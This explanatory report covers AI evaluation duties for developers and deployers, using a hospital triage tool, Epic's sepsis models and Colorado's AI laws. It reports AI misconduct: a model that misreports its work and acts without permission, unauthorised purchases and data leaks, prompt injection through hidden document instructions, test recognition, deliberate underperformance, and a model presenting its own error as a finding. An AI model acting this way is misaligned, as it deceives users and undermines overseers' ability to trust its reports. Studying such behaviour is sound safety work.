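Later that month OpenAI decided against releasing the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks alone, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* in The Wall Street Journal. But it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

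These were alignment tests, not capability tests. They measure how often a model does something unwanted that nobody asked for. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra this way in simulated offices, with vague instructions and confusing permissions, and counted unauthorised purchases, data leaks and similar outcomes. The rate was 3.4% for Astra, against 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate fell to 8.0% when OpenAI added instructions about when to ask for approval.

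OpenAI released a model with a Critical capability and withheld a later one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. A rule that required only dangerous-capability tests could have missed that behaviour. It is also much closer to the hospital's concerns, because an assistant that falsely reports having checked a blood result could hurt someone even without an attacker. The fall in Sol's rate suggests that some of this behaviour depends on instructions that the software company writes.

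### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above \$500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, assess their models against them and use outside evaluators. They must follow that framework and, when they release a new model, publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties, which include publishing the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

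The law doesn't name a test or set a pass mark. It requires a developer to run an uplift study before each release only if the developer has promised one in its framework. This makes a cautious company's promises legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced most of this with duties close to California's. As a result, neither state will require developers to run specified tests, although Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closer.

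### What the hospital can learn from the results

If the software company had built the triage assistant on GPT-6 Astra, the hospital could learn about some limits on the model's use. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model will help review and patch code but will refuse to write proof-of-concept attacks. The hospital could also learn about safeguards that affect its own work, such as those against instructions hidden in documents. A referral letter, for example, might contain a hidden instruction to ignore the rest of the file. Gray Swan, a testing company, estimated for OpenAI that such attacks on Astra succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for Sol. Those cases involved coding, tools and computer use, so the figure for referral letters could be quite different.

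None of this gives an error rate on the hospital's patients. The closest figure in the system card is Astra's score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks that clinicians might give a chatbot. Graders award points for what an answer contains, and OpenAI then adjusts for length because long answers tend to collect more points. Astra's answers scored 68.2 before the adjustment and averaged 3,185 characters. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, so Astra lost about 3.5 points. The adjusted score is useful for comparing chatbots, but a triage nurse sees a flag rather than a chatbot's answer, and the score doesn't mean that 64.7% of flags would be right. OpenAI also had to correct its health scores after publication because it had set up the test wrongly.

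Its other error rates would mislead a hospital for a different reason. OpenAI measured factual mistakes on conversations that users had already reported as containing mistakes, and warns that the rates will be much higher than in ordinary use. Hard cases are the right choice for comparing one model with the next, but they poorly represent the people who arrive at an emergency department.

The cybersecurity results may matter more to the hospital as a possible victim than as a customer. If models can now break into well-defended software, the hospital needs to fix security flaws in its network faster, whether or not it buys an AI product.

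### Limits that bear on the division

NIST acknowledges that even developers may lack the expertise to assess some risks, partly because governments and specialists closely guard the relevant knowledge. The human baselines for the virology test alone required 36 experts. The need for such expertise supports keeping this testing upstream of deployers, but not leaving it to developers alone. CDT wanted independent experts to help write threat profiles, design tests and examine models before release.

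The tests can also be dangerous to run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident centred on difficult problems from a hacking benchmark. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen the isolation and monitoring around its training systems. A hospital that ran hacking tests on the network holding its patient records would take a risk and learn very little.

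Test results can overstate or understate the danger a model poses in real conditions. NIST notes that an inexpensive test can indicate a danger that disappears under more realistic conditions. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might reveal greater capabilities. Astra scored 100% on one public hacking benchmark, but OpenAI suspects that the model's training data included some of the flaws used in the test. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own specialists did. Differences in targets, time and computing power may explain the different results. A customer who read only one of them would get a very different impression of the model from a customer who read only the other.

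A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI lists this among the limits on its alignment results, and sometimes sees models reason about how a grader will score them. In one biology test, early versions of Astra inferred from the name of a setting in the test software how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI has since retired that test. In a separate experiment, researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose, and its accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 85% to 69%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this secretly. The experiment makes a low score less reassuring, although it does not show that Astra would underperform on purpose without being told to. The hospital has a small advantage, because a batch of real arrival notes looks much more like ordinary work than a virology exam does.

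## What deployers validate: performance in the place of use

To use that advantage, the hospital should decide what counts as good enough before anyone sees the results. Staff who have watched the triage assistant flag a few dozen patients tend to define success as whatever it has been doing.

### Cases and correct answers

The hospital first writes down what a flag is for. "A flag sends a senior nurse to an adult patient within ten minutes" is specific enough to test. It excludes children and makes the consequences of each kind of error clear. A patient can die if an emergency is missed, while a false flag wastes a nurse's visit and makes staff trust the next flag a little less. The hospital can then say how many false flags it would accept. If it would send a nurse to ten patients to find one who needs a doctor at once, it accepts nine false flags for each correct one.

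Next, the hospital needs cases like those the assistant will handle. Consecutive arrivals are better than a selection, because people who choose cases tend to choose memorable ones with tidy notes. The period should include nights, weekends and some of the winter. If the software company used some of the hospital's records to adjust the assistant, the hospital can't also use those records to test it. Published research is little help here. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026), an article that argues for local evaluation, reports that only 5% of 519 studies of language models in health care used real patient data.

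Somebody then has to decide which patients needed urgent review, and this is often the hardest part. Two senior doctors could read each full record, including what happened later, without knowing whether the assistant flagged the patient, and a third could settle disagreements. They have to read the records of unflagged patients too, or the hospital won't find the cases the assistant missed. A quicker method is to count a patient as having needed urgent review if a particular event followed, such as a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. But if nurses treat a flagged patient early enough to prevent the transfer, this method would count a correct flag as a false one.

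### The silent run

Old records can make a product look better than it is because they include information that arrived after the assistant would have had to decide. For example, a record may contain a blood result from six in the morning when the decision was due at four. The hospital can avoid this by running the assistant silently, on live records, with its flags hidden from everyone treating patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used data from such a run at three hospitals near Boston. A silent run also uncovers routine faults, such as a laboratory feed that reaches the assistant an hour late.

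The hospital now has flags and correct answers, and can calculate three figures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the product flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the product leaves alone. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right. If $r$ is the proportion of patients who have the condition, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times r}{\text{sensitivity} \times r + (1-\text{specificity})(1-r)}.$$

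The formula shows why the assistant's flags were less reliable in the walk-in clinic than in the emergency department. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, PPV is about 47% where 10% of patients have the condition and about 14% where 2% do. A hospital that would accept nine false flags for each correct one could use such a product in both places, but one that wanted at least one flag in three to be right could use it only where the condition is more common.

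Sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals, because patients may be sicker or arrive later in their illness, and nurses may record different things. So a hospital can't rely on another hospital's figures and change only $r$ in the formula.

### How many patients it takes

To estimate a proportion $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

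cases. If it expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, $n$ is about 139. Those 139 must all be patients who have the condition, because sensitivity concerns nobody else. If 2% of arrivals have it, the hospital has to go through some 6,950 patients to find them. A department that sees 150 people a day would need about 46 days.

A small review measures sensitivity much less precisely. If 5% of a department's arrivals need urgent review, 500 old cases will include about 25 urgent ones, and a sensitivity of 90% will have a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way. That is enough to identify a product that doesn't work at all, but not to distinguish a good product from a mediocre one.

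Calculating separate figures for patient groups takes much more work. If 2% of arrivals are urgent and a fifth of those urgent patients are over 70, finding 139 urgent cases in that age group means going through about 34,750 arrivals, or nearly eight months' worth. The hospital can save time by pulling known cases from older records and adding a random sample of everyone else. It would then have to calculate PPV from the formula, because the sample would have an artificial mix of patients. The known cases would also be limited to those that doctors recognised, which are probably easier to detect.

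Tuttle and colleagues showed why the effort is worthwhile when they tested the second version of a sepsis warning model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. The model's specificity was 87.6% overall but only 67.8% in patients over 69, so it wrongly flagged almost a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. Among the youngest patients, it caught only 35% of sepsis cases, against 62% overall. But that group had just 54 cases, so the formula gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The model was probably worse at catching sepsis in young people, but the sample was too small to show how much worse.

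### Staff, thresholds and the months afterwards

The silent run measures the assistant alone, but the hospital will use it with nurses. Suppose the nurses catch 85 of every 100 urgent patients by themselves and the assistant catches 90. If the nurses stay as alert as before, and their misses are independent of the assistant's, the two together should catch 98 or 99. If the nurses stop looking at anyone without a flag, the total falls to 90. Only a trial with real staff can show which result is closer to the truth. The hospital could begin with old cases in a training room, including some in which the assistant is wrong, and then move to a few supervised shifts.

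The hospital chooses the threshold after this because the choice depends on how much extra work the staff can do. A lower threshold catches more emergencies but produces more false flags. The hospital can use the silent data to count both at each possible threshold, then choose the lowest one whose workload the nurses can manage. If even that threshold misses too many emergencies, the hospital should leave the assistant switched off.

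Once the flags are visible, the hospital keeps counting them and has doctors review a sample of unflagged patients. Alerts from Epic's sepsis model jumped when the covid pandemic began, even though cancelled operations had left fewer patients in the hospitals, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Most changes are slower. Bielick and colleagues describe a study of four medical models, covering 1.83 million records over two and a half years, in which performance declined gradually and most noticeably at one year.

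A successful product can also make its own measured performance look worse. If a flag brings a doctor early and the patient never deteriorates, the flag may look like a false alarm in the records. Measured PPV could therefore fall because the assistant has got worse or because staff have got better at responding to it, and doctors would have to read some of the records to find out which.

### Epic's sepsis model in Michigan

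Epic's first sepsis model is the best-known example of what can happen without local validation. The model, which isn't a language model, applies fixed weights to items in a patient's record and produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on past records from the University of Michigan's health system, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis by combining surveillance criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with a second definition that required both a diagnosis code and physical signs. By that standard, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or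 7%.

The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random scoring would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model got 0.63 in Michigan.

At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model produced alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709 (67%). About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reported that if staff re-evaluated patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to do 109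 evaluations to find one case.

An alert adds little when doctors are already treating the patient. Of the 843 patients the model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, about 38 for each of the 183 patients an alert might have helped. Doctors noticed 60% of the patients the model missed and gave them timely antibiotics.

Most of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each determined which patients had sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not think Epic had done its analysis wrongly. The company had measured how well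 the model predicted sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it, but hospitals buy such a product to find sepsis that doctors haven't recognised yet.

In a later Michigan analysis of 77,000 patients, the model's measured performance depended on which scores the researchers counted. With scores from the whole hospital stay, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). With only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the figure was about 53%, as HealthITAnalytics reported. The researchers suspected that the model was using signs in the record that doctors already thought the patient might have sepsis. A hospital that included scores from after that point could have validated the model carefully on thousands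 of its own patients and still approved it.

### Epic's response, and what came next

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement that Jercich quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that should come before real use. It said their threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to flag more patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

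Epic was right that the threshold affects the number of alerts, but raising it can't reduce the share of cases missed, which was already two-thirds, or change the AUROC, which summarises performance at every threshold. The point about the 183 patients is fair, and each hospital has to judge whether they justify nearly 7,000 flagged stays. By saying that each health system must set its own thresholds, Epic also concedes that its product needs local validation, which many hospitals skip.

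Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% fall in deaths among patients with sepsis. The study compared deaths before and after the alerts went live, so other improvements in care could explain some of the fall. A randomised trial in an emergency department is stronger evidence for Epic. Tarabichi and colleagues sent the alerts to doctors and pharmacists and concluded that patients got antibiotics sooner. Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions* contrasted this result with Michigan's. Even an inaccurate alert may help if someone has the job of acting on it, which is another reason to test a product with staff.

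Tests of the first model's accuracy at other sites mostly agreed with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results for 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window in two county emergency departments in Houston, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

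Epic trained the second version, released in 2022, on a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led the largest test of this version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model locally. Wong's team found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each system.

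| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% | PPV at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But a buyer couldn't have worked out from those figures what threshold to use. Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet MetroHealth had the higher PPV, because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis there, against 17% at Michigan. Wong, Currey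 and colleagues think one reason is that sepsis that begins in hospital, often in patients with several illnesses, is harder to predict than sepsis already present on admission.

The sensitivity figures leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting these cases as missed would lower the hospital's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. The lower figure is probably more useful for an emergency department, where the first hour matters most.

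Measured performance also depends on how researchers count alerts. Tuttle and colleagues took each patient's highest score and got an AUROC of 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged every score separately, as a nurse would see them, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts for some hours to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, apparently because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore include the muting rule in its silent run.

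By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### When the product writes text

Epic's model produces a number, which is easy to mark as right or wrong once the correct answers exist. The triage assistant also writes a few sentences explaining its flag, and many products built on language models produce only text. A summary of a patient's history can omit a penicillin allergy even if every sentence in it is true. The hospital needs a marking scheme that lists what an answer must contain and must not invent, and that penalises a missing allergy more than a missing date. At least two clinicians should mark some of the same answers, because if they often disagree, a small difference in score between two products means nothing.

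A language model could mark the answers more cheaply than clinicians. The hospital should first compare the model's marks with the clinicians' on a sample, and should preferably use a different model from the one that wrote the answers.

Because the assistant's output can vary, the hospital should run each case several times. An average sensitivity of 90% could mean that the assistant always misses the same tenth of urgent patients, or that it has a one-in-ten chance of missing each of them. Reading every record twice would help only in the second case, where it would cut misses to about one in a hundred if the readings were independent, but would also add false flags.

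Bielick and colleagues cite an evaluation on 2,400 real patient cases in which models gave inconsistent answers when researchers rephrased the prompts. Those models, such as GPT-3.5, are several generations old, so the error rates are out of date, but the check is still easy to run. The hospital should run it on cases that the software company didn't use to write the assistant's instructions. The same article describes models that gave correct answers even after researchers removed critical information. The hospital can copy that test by deleting the blood pressure from some records. If the assistant's explanation still mentions low blood pressure, the hospital can put little trust in its stated reasons.

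A nurse may find a fluent explanation harder to overrule than a score alone, so the training-room test should include wrong answers with convincing reasons.

### Equal on a benchmark, unequal at work

Benchmark rankings are a tempting but inadequate substitute for this testing, because models that rank about equally can perform differently on a deployer's own tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its staff's regular work and marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met that standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable averaged 17 points higher.

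A buyer who relied on the index might have chosen between the models on price. The gap on Epoch's tasks doesn't make Fable the better choice for a hospital, since those tasks involve work such as planning research and designing charts. Epoch is also a small organisation, and the gap may partly reflect which tasks it picked. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to use a product to grade its own output.

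The percentages also need careful reading. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes an earlier round with older models, explained that a score of 65% meant the output met 65% of the items on the marking scheme. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who checked only whether the report was clear and complete might have missed this mistake.

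### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a language model in the clinics where its users worked. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, had built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checks a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit and warns of possible mistakes, but leaves the decision to the clinician. The researchers, who came from Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians then rated a sample of the visits for errors.

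Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. These reductions also depended on Penda's work to fit the tool into its visits and persuade clinicians to use it, so another chain that bought the same software without doing that work might see much smaller reductions.

The result is encouraging, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in it. The physicians judged each visit from its written record, and the tool also prompts clinicians to write better notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than in the care. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in whether patients later said they felt better.

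## Colorado's 2024 AI Act and the 2026 law that replaced it

Colorado tried to divide legal duties between sellers and users of AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, dealt with algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of their age, race, disability or another protected characteristic. It covered AI systems that made consequential decisions, or were a substantial factor in them, in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. It did not require anyone to test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

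Colorado never enforced the 2024 Act. Lawmakers delayed it, a lawsuit led to a pause in enforcement, and in May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement. No one knows, therefore, whether the Act would have reduced discrimination or how many companies could have complied. But its text sets out in detail what developers and deployers had to do and what they had to tell each other, and comparing it with the new law shows which of those duties lawmakers kept.

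### A hiring tool

Both laws have health care exemptions that might cover the triage assistant, so a hiring tool makes a better example. Suppose the hospital buys one that scores each application for a nursing job from 0 to 100, and staff interview every applicant who scores above 70. A software company built the tool on a rented language model.

The hospital is the deployer. Most employers would have been deployers too. According to National Law Review, they would "almost certainly" have been deployers of high-risk systems, particularly in hiring. Under the Act, the developer is mainly the software vendor. The Act defined a developer as anyone who developed or substantially modified an AI system, but the main duties fell on developers of high-risk systems, meaning systems that influence consequential decisions. The firm that trained the language model could have argued that its general-purpose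 model was not high-risk. If that argument had succeeded, the Act would have covered the handover from vendor to hospital but not the earlier one from model firm to vendor.

### What the vendor had to hand over

The 2024 Act required the vendor to describe the tool's foreseeable uses and any uses it knew to be harmful or inappropriate. The vendor also had to summarise the kinds of data used in training, explain how it had checked that data for bias, and disclose the tool's known or reasonably foreseeable limitations. It had to describe how it had evaluated the tool for performance and discrimination before selling it, and how a person should use and monitor it. It also had to provide any other information the hospital needed to meet its own duties. The Act allowed the vendor to leave out trade secrets without telling the hospital.

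If the vendor learned after the sale, from its own testing or a customer's credible report, that the tool had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of. One hospital's report could therefore have led the vendor to warn all the others. But a hospital that discovered discrimination had to tell only the attorney general, so the vendor might never have heard about it.

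### What the hospital had to do

The hospital needed a risk-management programme that specified the people and processes it would use to find and reduce discrimination. The programme had to be reasonable given the hospital's size and a recognised framework, such as NIST's. SIIA had warned about this kind of borrowing from voluntary guidance.

The main document was an impact assessment, which the hospital or a contractor had to complete for the tool and repeat every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It covered the tool's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and what the hospital had done about that risk. It also had to list "any metrics used" to evaluate performance and describe how the hospital monitored the tool. The hospital had to provide this information only to the extent that it reasonably knew it or could get it. The hospital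 also had to review the tool once a year to check that it was not causing discrimination.

Most of these duties required a document and left the measuring optional:

| Duty under the 2024 Act | Who had it | Did it require measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the evaluation before sale | Vendor | It assumed some evaluation, but set no minimum |
| Disclose known and foreseeable limits | Vendor | No, though a vendor might need tests to find them |
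| List performance metrics in the impact assessment | Hospital | No, a hospital that used none had none to list |
| Describe monitoring | Hospital | No, it named no figures to collect |
| Review the tool every year for discrimination | Hospital | In effect yes, but with no method or pass mark |

For the annual review, the hospital would probably have compared interview rates. Suppose the tool gives interviews to 60 of 200 applicants under 40 and to 20 of 100 older applicants. The rates are 30% and 20%, a gap of 10 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on that gap is

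$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{200}+\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{100}}\approx 0.10,$$

or about 10 points either way, so chance alone could just about explain it. The Act did not say how large a gap should worry the hospital or how many applicants it needed to count. (New York City's hiring-audit law does specify a calculation of this kind.)

Even a careful review would have covered only part of local validation. A tool that scored applicants at random would favour no age group in the long run, but it would be useless for choosing nurses. A hospital could have complied with the Act without finding out whether high-scoring applicants were good at the job.

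### Reasonable care

Both parties also had a broader duty to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The vendor's duty covered only the uses it had intended and contracted for, while the hospital's covered whatever it did with the tool. If the hospital had used its nursing tool to choose managers, it would have been largely responsible for the risks of that use.

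If a company complied with its part of the Act and with any rules from the attorney general, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the hospital had seen the gap in interview rates widen and kept using the tool. Still, a hospital with complete paperwork would have started with an advantage even if its tool discriminated. The presumption therefore gave companies more reason to finish the required documents than to measure anything those documents left out. The attorney general could have changed that balance by using his power under the Act to make rules about what an impact assessment must contain.

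A separate defence did more to reward testing by protecting companies that found a violation through users' feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and then fixed it. To qualify, a company also had to follow recognised risk-management standards. Under the Act, running a system solely to test it for discrimination did not count as discrimination.

### Employers with fewer than 50 staff

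The Act would have excused a clinic with 40 employees that bought the same tool from the risk programme, the impact assessment, the annual review and a public statement about its AI systems. To qualify, the clinic had to have fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees and use the tool only in ways the vendor had disclosed. It had to keep its own data out of the tool's training and any further learning. It also had to show applicants any comparable impact assessment that the vendor had completed and supplied.

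The clinic would still have owed applicants reasonable care, notice that it was using the tool, reasons for a rejection and a chance to appeal, but it would have had no specific duty to examine the tool. The vendor would have had to supply information for other people's assessments, but not to write one itself. If the vendor had not written an assessment, the clinic would have had none to show applicants.

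The condition about training data makes sense because a clinic that retrains a tool changes what the vendor evaluated. A clinic could have tested the tool on old applications without breaking that condition, but a clinic this small hires too few nurses to learn much from its own figures. The vendor could have pooled results from many clinics, and requiring it to do so would have made the exemption much easier to defend.

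### Delay, a lawsuit and repeal

The Act passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Supporters wanted the companies that make and use AI to be accountable for fairness. A sponsor's press release, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), called the Act's transparency and accountability standards reasonable.

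Business critics thought the risk-management duties were too broad and objected to the impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The complaint is plausible for smaller employers, since a company with 60 staff would have had to do the same kinds of paperwork as one with 6,000, even if its programme could be simpler. But the state never enforced these duties, so there is no record of which ones small employers could not carry out, and evidence about their data, staff and money has to come from elsewhere.

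The duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, lawmakers moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to an update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024). A working group set up by Governor Jared Polis then proposed substantial changes, StateScoop reported.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the Act. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the Act's discrimination rules would force developers to re-engineer their models' outputs to match the state's preferred viewpoints, violating their right to free speech. It also relied on the constitutional rules about interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, in the first federal attempt to invalidate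 a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order. One of its officials said the Act threatened national and economic security by promoting "ideological bias", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. These arguments were mostly about what a state may demand of a model's outputs and had little to do with who should test the model.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that on 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also barred enforcement over any violations that occurred up to 14 days after that ruling. Lawmakers passed the replacement on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the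 2024 Act and the new law.

The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, when most of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) begins to apply. The old duties therefore seem to have taken legal effect on 30 June 2026, six months before the repeal. But Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce them that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, and the Act gave nobody else the power to enforce them.

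### The new law, duty by duty

The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision, such as a tool that scores nurses' job applications. It generally does not cover a tool that only summarises the applications for a human reader, although an applicant could also miss out on an interview because a summary left out a qualification.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
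|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Vendor and employer | No such duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Vendor's documents | Uses, training data, known and foreseeable limits, evaluation before sale, instructions | Uses, training data, known limits, instructions |
| Changes to the tool | Vendor updates a public statement within 90 days of a substantial modification | Vendor notifies each employer of material updates within a reasonable time |
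| Risk programme, impact assessment, annual review | Employer, unless exempt | None |
| Before a decision | Notice to the applicant | Notice, which can be a prominent public one |
| After a rejection | Reasons, correction of data, human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
| Small employers | Exempt from several duties | No exemption |
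| Fixing a violation | A defence for companies that find and fix it themselves | Usually 60 days to fix it after the attorney general's notice |

The most important change for testing may be that the vendor no longer has to describe in its documents how it evaluated the tool, and has to disclose only known limitations. A vendor that has never compared scores by age may therefore have nothing to disclose about age.

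The rule on updates is better than the old one. The vendor has to tell each customer about changes that are likely to affect the tool's outputs or performance, including changes to model parameters and default settings. The hospital would then know when to recheck the tool, although the law does not require a recheck. The firm that trained the underlying model may not have to give this notice. It counts as a developer if it markets its model for use in such decisions, but not if the vendor builds the model into a hiring tool without the firm's knowledge.

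The 2024 Act already included notice and human review, but the new law defines the review more closely. The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and must not simply accept the tool's score. This could help an applicant whose experience the tool misread. But review is a poor way to discover that the tool marks down older nurses, because the reviewer sees one application at a time, and only when a rejected applicant asks.

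The clinic with 40 staff would no longer be exempt, because the 2026 law applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But the clinic would have much less to do than a large employer would have had under the old Act.

The hospital's triage assistant is almost entirely outside the new law. The Colorado General Assembly excluded most organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law, except for their employment decisions. The hospital must give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, but this law does not require it to check whether they work.

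### Who pays when a tool discriminates

The new law relies on liability to do some of what the duty of care was meant to do. If a rejected applicant wins a case under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, the court divides the fault between the vendor and the hospital. If the damages are \$100,000 and the court finds the vendor 70% at fault, the vendor would normally owe \$70,000 and the hospital \$30,000. But the vendor is liable only if the hospital used the tool in a way the vendor had intended, advertised or agreed to.

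The law does not define fault. Courts will have to decide how much to blame a vendor that never tested for age bias, or a hospital that never checked its own interview rates. If they treat these omissions as serious, liability could encourage more testing than the old paperwork requirements would have. It could also discourage some organisations from testing, because a hospital that measures a gap and does nothing about it has produced evidence against itself.

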